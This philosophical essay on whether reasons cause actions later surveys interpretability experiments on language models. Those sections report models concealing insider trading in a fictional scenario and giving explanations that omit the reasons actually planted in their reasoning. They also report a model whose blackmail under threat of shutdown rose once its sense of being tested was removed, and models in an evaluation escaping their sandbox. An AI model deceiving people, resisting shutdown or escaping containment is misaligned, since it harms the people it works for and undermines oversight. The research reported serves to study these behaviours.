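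Sehon's better argument is that we can tell which reason a person acted on by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, so we don't need to mention causes. Barry accepts that this would vindicate anti-causalism if it worked, but offers a case in which it seems to fail. Robyn is so afraid of her cat that there is less than a 5% chance that she will bring herself to move it off her keyboard. She decides to do it, waves her hand, and the cat leaps off. In most situations very like hers she would have done nothing, yet she clearly acted intentionally. Barry concludes that what actually happened determines whether she acted intentionally, whatever she would have done otherwise. Sehon could reply that we should hold fixed the courage she found on this occasion and ask what she would then have done if moving the cat had required clapping. That reply seems reasonable, but it again requires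 him to choose his counterfactuals carefully.

Sehon's main argument that beliefs and desires don't cause behaviour doesn't rely on deviant cases. As Stoutland reports in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon expects physiology to give a complete causal history of our movements. So a mental state must either be identical with one of the physical causes in that history or not be a cause of behaviour. Sehon denies that mental states are identical with physical states, and concludes that they don't cause behaviour.

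Davidson could accept the complete physical history, because he held that the onset of a want *is* a physical event. Stoutland instead rejects the assumption that only physical science deals with causes. Whoever is right, the argument does not depend on the climber example.

### Is citing a reason causal explanation?

To infer from the failure of reduction that explanation by reasons isn't causal, one must assume that we can say in purely causal terms when each kind of causal explanation applies. This assumption seems false. "The crash happened because the driver was negligent" is a causal explanation, but nobody can say what negligence is without mentioning how much care drivers *ought* to take.

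An anti-causalist may answer that this explanation has two parts: the driver's failure to look, which caused the crash, and the fact that he ought to have looked, which is not a cause. If we divide "he let go in order to be rid of the weight" in the same way, we get a causal part and a part about the goal. That is the composite view, which even Wilson found coherent. It implies that explaining an action by a reason involves more than causal explanation, but not that such explanations are non-causal.

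Keil holds that deviance is endemic to any theory that makes "definitional or explanatory use of a causal connection", so he thinks giving up the definition won't by itself solve the problem. He is right that a causalist can't explain the deliberate climber's action just by saying that his wish caused his hand to open, because the nervous climber's wish did too. She must also say that the wish was his reason. But she can do this without defining what it is for a wish to be someone's reason, much as a court can find that negligence caused a crash without a definition of negligence that covers every case.

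An anti-causalist could instead make it true by definition that no explanation is both causal and teleological. Barry finds something like this in both of his opponents. Sehon says that a teleological explanation cites a future state of affairs *rather than* an earlier state that caused the behaviour, and Wilson says that the relevant sense of "causation" is "patently nonteleological". Barry sees no reason for a causalist to agree, since we freely use causal and teleological language together elsewhere. Sehon himself accepts that when we say a heat-seeking missile turned north in order to follow its target, the explanation reduces to a causal one. So on his view the words "in order to" exclude causes only where no such reduction is possible, and the argument again needs the premise that negligence refutes.

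It is also unclear whether showing that reasons are causes is enough to show that explanations citing them are causal. Barry mentions a broad notion on which an explanation is causal if it gives *any* information about an event's causes. On that notion, any explanation that cites something causally related to the action is causal. So he thinks that anyone who wants explanations by reasons to be non-causal must say that having a reason has no effect on what we do, and must then explain how it makes any difference.

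Löhrer, drawing on G. F. Schueler, separates the two claims. Causation relates events however we describe them, but how much an explanation explains depends on the description. "Oedipus struck the rude old man" and "Oedipus struck his father" report the same blow, but only the second helps us understand the rest of the story. If Davidson shows only that the onset of some want caused a movement under some physical description, he has shown that there is a causal explanation, but not that "because he wanted a haircut" is one. On the broad notion, it would be one as long as it gave some information about the causes. So part of the disagreement is about how much causal information an explanation must give to count as causal.

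### Causes without laws

Stoutland used to deny that explanations by reasons are causal. He now thinks that philosophers who deny this, including his past self, usually mean only that such explanations don't rest on strict general laws. He agrees that they don't, and he agrees with Sehon that common-sense psychology does not reduce to physics. But he holds that an explanation is causal whenever it makes intelligible why something began, stopped or continued when it would not otherwise have done so. Citing laws, as physics does, is only one way to give such an explanation.

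In Stoutland's example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because she is poor. She may really be rich and only pretending to be poor, but his reason still explains what he did, because he believed she was poor. Her need was enough to make him give on this occasion, but it doesn't follow that he would give again, even in the same circumstances. Stoutland takes from Anscombe the idea that a cause can be enough to bring something about without making it inevitable.

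Stoutland considers two objections. The first is that physics already provides a complete account of the causes of physical events. He does not accept this, but argues that even if it were true, it would follow only that common-sense explanations are not part of physics. The second, due to Jaegwon Kim, is that nothing can have two complete and independent explanations. Stoutland answers that we always explain something *as described*. If someone jumps from a high window, the law of gravity explains the event as the fall of an object, but not as someone's jumping. Similarly, when someone waves, a neuroscientist can explain the event as a movement of muscles, and a friend can explain it as a wave.

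This general notion of cause also fits the nervous climber. His hand would not have slipped without his wish, and the wish makes the slipping intelligible. Stoutland's distinction between describing behaviour by what the person meant by it and explaining that behaviour excludes the case. When someone waves to a friend, "waving" is a teleological description, because it says what he meant by moving his arm. But the explanation is that his friend waved first, so it needn't mention a further goal. If he waves to get a taxi, the explanation mentions a goal too. The climber meant nothing by the opening of his hand, so we can't describe it as something he did intentionally, and there is no action for a reason to explain.

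So Stoutland uses causes to explain actions and goals to describe them. This is attractive because it allows Sehon to be right about what people do and Davidson about why they do it. But it leaves open what makes it true that one man meant to open his hand and the other didn't. If nothing further explains this, Stoutland's "meant" is as basic as Wilson's "directed".

### A different kind of cause

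David Horst argues that the usual causal theory can't explain why, when we act intentionally, it is no accident that we do what we intend. On that theory, an intention causes a movement, and the movement happens to be the one intended. Horst proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that represents its effect.

The climber who is unnerved by his own intention to let go has an intention that both represents and causes the opening of his hand. So Horst needs to say that the intention causes its effect *by* representing it, and explaining this "by" looks a lot like explaining "in the right way". A causalist may also say that sensitivity already explains why the match between intention and movement is no accident, since a different intention would have produced a different movement. This is a good answer for ordinary actions, but it also implies that the match is no accident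 when a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions and moves her body accordingly. Some people will take that as a reason to think Horst is looking for something more.

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, calls it "quite true and obvious" that activity is intentional action directed at a goal if and only if the intention to achieve that goal causes it in a non-deviant way. But he objects to using this claim as an account of when we should say that an activity has a purpose. Such an account would be useless if we could tell whether a causal chain was deviant only by checking whether it led to an intentional action.

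Stout's main objection is different, because he thinks that a causalist with a good notion of a causal process could solve the problem of deviance. He objects that we can't attribute intentions to someone before we can attribute purposeful activity to her, because what it is to have an intention depends on how she would behave in indefinitely many situations. He wants to explain intentions by appealing to purposeful activity, which reverses the causalist's order of explanation.

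He therefore begins with facts outside the mind. Suppose Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. Stout disagrees with most philosophers, who would say that the real reason was Boris's belief that he could not afford it, because he would have returned the jacket even if that belief had been false. On Stout's account, an action results from a causal process that adapts what it produces to whatever is in fact rational to do. He insists that explaining an action by its purpose is a kind of causal explanation, because someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know what made it happen, and an explanation by purpose can answer that question.

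The process that loosened the climber's hold did not adapt to what was rational. If he had needed to squeeze a catch to get rid of the weight, his hand would still have gone limp. So Stout's account gives the right result, much as the sensitivity condition does, but without mentioning intentions.

Mistakes are harder for Stout to explain. If Boris had misread his bank statement, the facts would not have justified returning the jacket, but he would still have returned it for a reason. Stout could say that the process usually adapts to what is rational and was responding to bad information this time, but then we need to know how often it can go wrong and still count as that process. His causal explanation also uses the notion of what is *rational*, which isn't itself causal. He therefore accepts the claims about causation and causal explanation, but not reduction as I stated it above.

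### Doing without a general criterion

Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* (2009) that a causal theory needs no general criterion for excluding deviant chains. He was responding to Markus Schlosser, whose criterion is that when we act, our mental states cause our movements *in virtue of their content*. The climber's intention causes his movement only through nervousness, which has no content, so the intention does not cause the movement in virtue of its content.

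Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) reports Tännsjö's objection that an intentional action can contain steps without content. When someone kicks a ball, her wish to kick it causes many small leg movements that are not responses to the content of that wish. Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* replied to the objection and kept the assumption that mental states have effects in virtue of their content.

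Di Nucci suggests that a causalist can accept that these small movements are not intentional. Kicking the ball is intentional, but raising the leg by 12 centimetres needn't be. A more direct answer is that the small movements depend on what the player means to do, even if she never thinks about them. If she had meant to chip the ball over the goalkeeper instead of driving it low, many of them would have been different. The climber's nervousness does not adjust his fingers to his plans in this way. So the objection succeeds against the demand that every step have content, but not against the sensitivity condition.

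A causalist who isn't attempting a reduction needs a criterion no more than a judge needs a definition of negligence. We can see without one that the climber didn't let go. But a criterion is most useful when we are unsure. We disagree about Norm, whose body the Martians moved as he intended, and a causalist without a criterion has nothing further to tell us about him.

### Control instead of causes

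Di Nucci thinks we should stop trying to repair causalism. He argues that deviant cases persuade us only because the agent lacks control. The climber doesn't control the rope, and the gunman doesn't control the pigs. He concludes that we already take control to be necessary for action, so a theory on which an action's causes alone make it an action must be false. He admits that this is too quick, because a causalist may be able to explain control in terms of causes.

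He therefore tries to show that causalists can't account for control by adding detail to the agent's plan. Ian means to shoot Jen through the forehead, and the bullet takes exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero steered it from halfway. Ian didn't kill Jen, even though everything went according to plan. The case works well against the view that a person succeeds intentionally if things go sufficiently as she planned, but less well against a causalist who also requires that she succeed through her own skill.

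Di Nucci proposes replacing causes with Harry Frankfurt's notion of *guidance*. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he does nothing. The car is still moving under his guidance, because he is able and prepared to intervene if necessary. On this view, a movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens, whatever caused it. The nervous climber could not have stopped his hand from opening, so he was not guiding it.

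Di Nucci denies that each action must be caused by a mental state about that action. He does not deny that actions have causes, or even that intentions may be among them. Mele says the driver coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci answers that the driver may only want to get home, and coasting doesn't get in the way. This seems right, but the driver's wish to get home would still have to affect what he did if the car began to swerve. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the guidance would be his. So the example counts against strict causalism like Davidson's more than against the claim that reasons are causes.

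Guidance also leaves Davidson's challenge unanswered. Larry guides his steps to Gus's shop in the same way whether he is going for a haircut or for a cream soda. Di Nucci thinks the problem of deviance arose because causalists tried both to define intentional action and to explain it by reasons. Separating the two tasks may be wise, but explaining why Larry went then requires another theory.

### Who is doing the guiding?

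Frankfurt recognized that a mechanism, rather than the person, guides some purposive movements. When someone shivers, her body adjusts the shivering to the cold, but she isn't guiding it. So we still need to know what makes guidance the person's own. *Reasons and Action Explanation* treats this problem as separate from the threat to reduction, so a causalist who gave up reduction would still face it, as would everyone else.

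A story by David Velleman, which Barry quotes, illustrates the problem. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. His friend's offhand remarks provoke him into increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this made his replies sharp. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused what he said. But he can believe that all this happened without his help. Barry is tempted to say that Velleman lost control of himself.

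An anti-causalist can't easily dismiss this case. Velleman's replies suited the goal of ending the friendship, and part of him valued that goal. A follower of Anscombe has a better reply, because Velleman would not have said at the time that he was speaking sharply in order to end the friendship. But people often fail to recognize their own motives, and another friend who watched the quarrel might reasonably think that Velleman had meant to end the friendship all along.

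*Reasons and Action Explanation* suggests that the answer is some version of the idea that acting has a "constitutive or formal" aim. A constitutive aim is one that a person must have to count as doing a certain thing. Someone who doesn't care about reaching checkmate, for example, may only be pushing chess pieces around. If acting had such an aim, a person who followed her reasons would be doing something that is part of being an agent, instead of merely having inner states that produce movements. Because the proposal uses an aim to explain what acting is, it won't satisfy anyone who wants a reductive account.

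### Löhrer's stalemate

Löhrer concluded in 2006 that causalists and teleologists had reached a stalemate, because causalists lacked a causal notion of deviance and teleologists had trouble with counterfactual situations. He thought the teleologists' criticisms of causalism were better than their own theory. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, mentions a similar, long-standing complaint that non-causal accounts rely mainly on negative arguments and lack a positive thesis.

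Löhrer objects that Sehon works backwards. We normally start with a goal and look for a way to reach it, but Sehon starts with what someone did and looks for the goal it would best serve. Löhrer compares this with Pascal's satire on the Jesuits, in which a duel is sinful if a man fights for revenge but permissible if he fights to defend his honour, so he only needs to name the right goal. Löhrer adds that people can reach one goal by many means and use one means for many goals. It can therefore be hard to tell whether someone pursued the goal we have in mind by an unusual route or pursued a different goal.

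The comparison with Pascal isn't entirely fair, because Sehon is describing how we find out about someone's goal, and he can agree that she had it before she acted. A detective also infers the motive from the deed, even though the motive came first. But the difficulty about unusual routes is real, and it is the teleologist's version of the problem of the wild pigs.

Löhrer's tentative remedy is to tie goals more closely to means. He suggests thinking of a goal as a rule that determines what counts as carrying it out, with a standard way of doing so that we can compare other ways to. Someone who thinks that bombing a country is the best way to bring it peace should then ask whether bombing and negotiating would achieve the same goal. He admits that this works best for activities with a standard procedure, and that it is doubtful whether it covers going to a café to meet friends.

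The stalemate is over how to explain what it is for behaviour to have a goal. A causalist who has given up reduction is not trying to explain this in causal terms, so she can accept that neither side has succeeded and still hold that our reasons affect what we do. An anti-causalist who agrees that they do has little left to deny except that citing a reason *means* citing a cause. The table lists their positions.

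| Position | Causation: reasons cause actions | Causal explanation: citing a reason is citing a cause | Reduction: a causal definition without goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barry | Yes | Yes | A causalist doesn't need it |
| Stoutland | Yes, but not by strict laws | Yes, but not as in physics | No |
| Stout | Yes | Yes | No, since he relies on what is rational |
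| Horst | Yes, as a special kind of cause | Yes | Not in the usual causal terms |
| Tännsjö | Compatible with deviance | Compatible with deviance | Needs no general criterion |
| Di Nucci | Possibly, but not for every action | Not necessarily | No |
| Wilson | Leaves it open | Sees no good argument for it | No |
| Sehon | No, only physical states do | No | No |
| Anscombe's followers | Not as separate events that produce the movement | No | No |

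## Intervening inside a language model to find out why it acted

An onlooker who sees the climber's hand open has to infer why it opened. Someone studying a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time, can record every number the program computes on the way to its output, change some of them, and run it again from the same starting point. Researchers now use this method to investigate why a model produced a particular output.

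In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) takes his standard of evidence from Davidson. He asks what would show that a model deceives someone, as opposed to producing text that happens to mislead. If a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it, a quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it. Anyone who looks only at the record will call this deceit, though the two tosses are independent. Shkolnikov wants causal evidence that the objective we attribute to a system "actually organizes its behavior", since a reason can fit an action without being why the agent acted.

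### What a false answer leaves open

Shkolnikov tested two models whose internal numbers anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model gives a score to every word or part of a word (a *token*) that could come next, and a separate procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov read the scores before a token was picked, so he could separate the model's scoring from the effect of random selection. In these experiments he changed the wording of the prompt, not the model's internal states.

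He began with reports of past choices. He showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run reached this point with the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt said that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned 8 a probability of about 99.9%. When he put a randomly picked number into the conversation, the models kept to it about 99% of the time and would explain why they had chosen it.

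He then gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The models sometimes gave false answers even when they had scored the true answer higher. The procedure for picking answers made this possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, but in those cases about one answer in five was false.

To find out whether the chance to mislead someone affects the scores, he used a story in which the model plays Alpha, a trading system that has profited from a confidential tip. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. Telling the models that Amy knew nothing else about the trade, rather than that she already knew about the tip, moved them further towards concealment, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how he phrased the question. It was 59 and 25 points when "Yes" meant admitting the tip, but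 only 8 and 1 when "No" did. A follow-up meant to show that Amy's beliefs caused the difference was inconclusive.

Telling the models in the prompt that Alpha's aim was to maximize returns raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains. It still raised concealment, by 3 and 4 points, when concealment would forfeit them. If the stated aim had been guiding the answers, it should have lowered concealment in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably pass his checks on whether they had taken in the rules about gains.

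Finally, he compared a prompt that gave Alpha an objective and a motive for concealment with one that also spelled out the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He fixed the design of this experiment in advance, but settled the analysis rules only after he had begun collecting data.

### Whose objective?

Shkolnikov concludes that none of his designs shows the deceptive objective to be the model's own. In each, the objective or the strategy came from the prompt or could have come from the training text. Software that keeps prompting a model to continue can also sustain an objective. Training and input determine what a model produces, apart from random sampling, which doesn't supply an objective. So an explanation that mentions only objectives from outside the model will always fit the behaviour. As far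 as he knows, no existing experiment avoids this problem.

He applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems. The prompt had set the task, and the surrounding software kept calling the models until a stopping condition set from outside was met. He considers the incident strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malicious aims of their own.

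This conclusion rests more on his definition than on his data. If an objective is a model's own only when neither training nor prompt supplied it, varying the prompt could never reveal one. But experiments can address whether an objective controlled the output, which is a separate question from where it came from.

### Following the record that should decide

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tests control without asking about origins. A language agent is a program in which a language model keeps records, makes plans and takes actions. Jia asks whether the final action follows the record that ought to decide it. In each trial the model picks one of six actions, such as "choose option A", "veto" or "defer". The correct action changes when the decisive record changes, but not when only an irrelevant detail does. The main experiment contained 57,816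 scored answers.

In a stricter test, Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.8% of the time with the decisive record in the prompt and 3.7% of the time when Jia removed only that record. Two other models, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, scored 100% when the prompt contained only the decisive record and at most 21% without it. The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the record included a code for the action and the models only had to follow it. It is more telling that, when given a record from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed the wrong record 96% of the time and qwen3-max did so 53% of the time.

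Jia also tested six models on a task closer to ordinary work, in which they had to find the file that needed changing for each of 300 reports of software faults. A score for how closely a model's answers depended on the decisive information helped to predict whether it would succeed. Adding the score to the other available predictors raised a standard measure of predictive accuracy from 0.873 to 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

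So a piece of text in the prompt can control the action. Jia adds that "causal" here refers to changes made to prompts and records, and that the experiments do not identify a mechanism inside the model.

### How to change an internal state

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which every layer reads and updates. The model uses the final version of the list to score possible next tokens. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to states such as "the passage is in Spanish."

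1. *Locate the state.* Researchers record activations from many texts, some in Spanish and some not, and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell them apart. The pattern the probe relies on is a candidate for the state.
2. *Change it.* They can remove the pattern (*ablation*), add more of it (*steering*), or overwrite the activation with one recorded while the model was processing a different text (*activation patching*).
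3. *Measure the output.* They let the model continue and check whether its output changed in the way they had predicted.
4. *Make a matching change elsewhere.* Any disturbance may affect the output, so they also make a change of the same size at random. In *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) the researchers call this a "placebo".

Locating a state shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) therefore treats it as stronger evidence when changing the state produces the predicted change in output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused state to a scoreboard, which keeps track of a game without affecting it.

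The change can be specific. An *attention head* is a component that fetches information from earlier in the text. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), researchers separately replaced what a head looks for, what it finds and what it passes on. They used such replacements to steer a model towards a chosen sub-goal and to study when the model selects its next sub-goal.

Researchers often find it hard to change a model's action by altering an internal state, even when they can read that state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted fairly well how firmly a model was settled on one action (the correlation was 0.77). The researchers then pushed the same representation towards a different action, and the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases. A random push of the same size did just as well. However, they had no intervention that was known to work on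 this model, so their method of pushing may be at fault. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), steering a model's internal representation of the situation in strategic games did change which action it chose, but only weakly.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report clearer effects in Anthropic's Claude models. To find patterns linked to particular words, they calculated how a small change to the activation at a given layer would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand passages to separate a general readiness to produce the word from the pattern's effects in any one passage.

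One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, the pattern for "spider" appears in the middle layers. The researchers exchanged it for the pattern for "ant". If *h* is the activation, **s** and **a** are the patterns for "spider" and "ant", and *c*ₛ and *c*ₐ are the amounts of each in *h*, the new activation is

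*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ₐ − *c*ₛ)**s** + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₐ)**a**

The intervention changes an activation with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" so that it has one unit of "spider" and five of "ant", and leaves the rest unchanged. The model now answers "6".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that depend on an unstated intermediate step. After the swap, the model's top choice was the answer that fitted the new intermediate step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "ant" might have some "6" mixed into it, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly and not the step before it. To check, they also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate step had to come earlier in the stack of layers than swaps of the answer to take effect, by a median of about 17% of the stack, as we would expect if the model first works out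 the animal and then uses it.

A successful swap shows that the model's answer to this prompt depends on the pattern, but a failed one shows much less. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the subject of a question, such as France for China, and asked for various facts about it. The new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred where the original pattern was weak, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them with patterns that this method doesn't find.

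### Which states a model can put into words

The same team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. The pattern for "soccer" was present just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped it for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

This doesn't yet show that these patterns have a special role in reporting, because any other representation of rugby might have worked as well. So the researchers split the model's whole representation of a concept into the part made up of these word patterns and the rest. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. The researchers then made swaps of equal size with each part and counted how often the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers.

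| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept made up of word patterns | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

Even the 5% disappeared when the researchers stopped the rest of the concept from reactivating the word patterns in later layers. So the model can report a small part of what it represents but, at least in this task, hardly any of the rest.

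A state that a model can report doesn't necessarily produce everything the model does. Gurnee and colleagues had a model perform different tasks on eight short passages while they replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", or made a similar exchange. For a Spanish passage, the swap changed the language the model named and the famous author it chose, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" was present in every task but affected only some of them.

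A test on eleven other passages concerned line length. When the model continues a text that has line breaks, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so something in it must track their length. Yet no number patterns appeared while it did this, and swapping numbers did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number patterns appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The question put the number into a form the model could report. The reported count was accurate, but the patterns behind it did not place the line break.

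The researchers point out that their method finds only patterns for single tokens, so it would miss a state that takes several words to express. They also chose the patterns for their connection with words, which guaranteed some link with reporting but did not guarantee that the rest of the representation would contribute so little.

### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. We can ask whether the answer depends on the written steps, and whether the model will name what produced the answer if someone asks it why.

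Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, studied written reasoning steps in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each puzzle required the model to look up two to six facts about invented names, one after another, and write down each result. They overwrote the activations at one of these written results with activations from a run in which that step came out differently. They counted a success only if the final answer became the one that the altered step implied.

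For Qwen3-4B this happened in 76.9% of 851 attempts, compared with 11.3% when they overwrote a random position. The usual test, editing the written text, changed the answer in 88.2% of cases, so they conclude that it exaggerates how far answers depend on written steps. Patching itself may account for some of the gap, because patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded in only 83% of cases. The smaller model depended on its steps less, and its dependence fell from 68% on puzzles with two steps to 30% on those with six. Both models come from the same family and the puzzles were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to other models or tasks.

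Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions whose answers almost always included one particular item. For example, when asked to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", the models almost always named Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning, as if the model had produced it, giving a reason to leave that item out. An extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. A plausible one was that pseudo-scientists had exploited his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had left him out. They collected 45,000 answers to the original questions and 30,000 explanations.

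| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included it after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included it after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Gave the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Gave the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The planted reasons changed the answers, but the models usually left them out of their explanations and gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting a variety of fields. The researchers had planted the reason and compared the answers with runs that lacked it, so they knew what had changed the list, which nobody knows in ordinary use.

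The number of explanations, 30,000, is the same as the number of answers with a planted reason, so the explanations seem to include cases where the model had kept Einstein and had nothing to admit. This would lower the figures for DeepSeek-R1 in particular, but it can't explain the 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also found that patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while the models gave unrelated explanations. They observed these patterns without altering them, so we can't tell whether the patterns helped produce the explanations.

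Probing a model's internal state after it has explained itself is also a poor way to check the explanation. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers trained a model that decides whether to intervene and gives one of five types of reason. Probes applied after the model had written out its reasoning matched the stated reason better than the correct one. But the activations by then contained the written explanation, so the probes may only have detected that text. A probe applied earlier may come before the model has formed a definite reason.

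### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing why a model did *not* do something. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while it was still reading the emails, and in 71% of the runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

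The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the scenario another 180 times. The model now mentioned a test in 3% of the runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). So the suspicion of a test had been one of the things keeping the model from blackmail, but not the only one, since the model still declined in the other 167 runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

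The removed patterns included those for "experiment", "dummy" and "testing", which have other uses, so removing them may have affected more than the suspicion. The researchers also warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using any of the patterns their method can read, just as Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage without using its pattern for "Spanish".

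## Applying each reading to a system that can be inspected

The experiments on language models removed or replaced a state and recorded how the output changed. To compare how Davidson, Sehon and Anscombe would judge such a system, we need a case like Larry's, in which two goals favour the same act, and one like the climber's, in which a goal causes the act it favours, but by the wrong route. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

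### An agent that deletes a file

A company uses a language-model agent to look after a shared disk. The agent has two standing goals, to keep a tenth of the disk free and to keep no customer's records for longer than seven years. It deletes a large archive of nine-year-old customer records. This serves both goals, and researchers want to know which one the agent deleted the archive for.

For each goal, they have found a pattern in the model's activations that goes with it, and they can remove either pattern. They restart the agent a thousand times under each condition, from the moment before it dealt with the archive. The runs differ because the program picks each token partly at random. We can call this the orderly agent.

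They do the same with the garbling agent, another agent on a similar disk. Its disk is nearly full, and the pattern for its goal of freeing space has become so strong that it interferes with the part of the model that writes commands. The agent is about to open the archive to check the dates, but the command often comes out garbled, and some garbled commands delete the archive. So the goal causes a deletion that frees space, much as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight made his hand slip.

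In the table, the *operative* goal is the one whose removal makes the difference. For the orderly agent this is privacy, and for the garbling agent it is space.

| What the researchers changed | Orderly agent deletes the archive | Garbling agent deletes the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 34% |
| Removed the space goal | 90% | 2% |
| Removed the privacy goal | 6% | 33% |
| Replaced the operative goal with a meaningless pattern of the same strength | 7% | 31% |
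| Made the operative goal require a different step | 4% (takes the other step in 87%) | 33% (takes the other step in 1%) |
| Marked the archive "never delete" | 1% | 32% |

For the orderly agent, the different step was to strike out the customers' names, because the company now wanted to keep old records in anonymous form. For the garbling agent, the researchers moved the archive to another disk and left only a link to it. Deleting the link would free no space, so the agent had to empty a folder of temporary files instead.

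### Does the agent have goals at all?

The description so far credits both agents with goals, and writers on artificial agency disagree about whether any such system has them.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the answer in how a system learned. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings by way of an internal state that correlates with that feature. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures, meets it too, since it learned to answer "panda" by way of an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of what that makes possible later, and therefore it pursues no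 goals.

Butlin therefore requires that the learning itself respond to such effects. This happens in *reinforcement learning*, where a system's outputs change its situation and a numerical reward guides what it learns. In one version, the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking step *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

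*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best step available there, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening an archive earns no immediate reward and has an estimated value of 0.2, but leads to a situation where deleting has an estimated value of 1. If *γ* is 0.9, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the estimate for opening rises, and the system comes to open archives because of what opening them leads to.

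Butlin counts systems that learn like this as agents, even after their training has stopped. He doesn't count a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of a text, because during that training its predictions don't affect the text it is given next.

Butlin's test concerns a system's history, so we can't tell whether a system passes by removing its present states. Someone could train a copy of the orderly agent just by correcting it wherever its output differed from the original's. The copy might match the original in every row of the table, and Butlin would still deny that it acts.

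His test may also count the garbling agent's deletions as actions. He says an output is an action if the system produces it as a result of learning that responds to later effects. If training rewarded the garbling agent whenever its disk gained room, it also rewarded garbled commands that happened to delete something, and so would have tended to preserve whatever garbled them. The agent's deletions would then result from the required kind of learning, even though it still deletes the link when that frees no space. So deviance can be a problem for an account based on history too.

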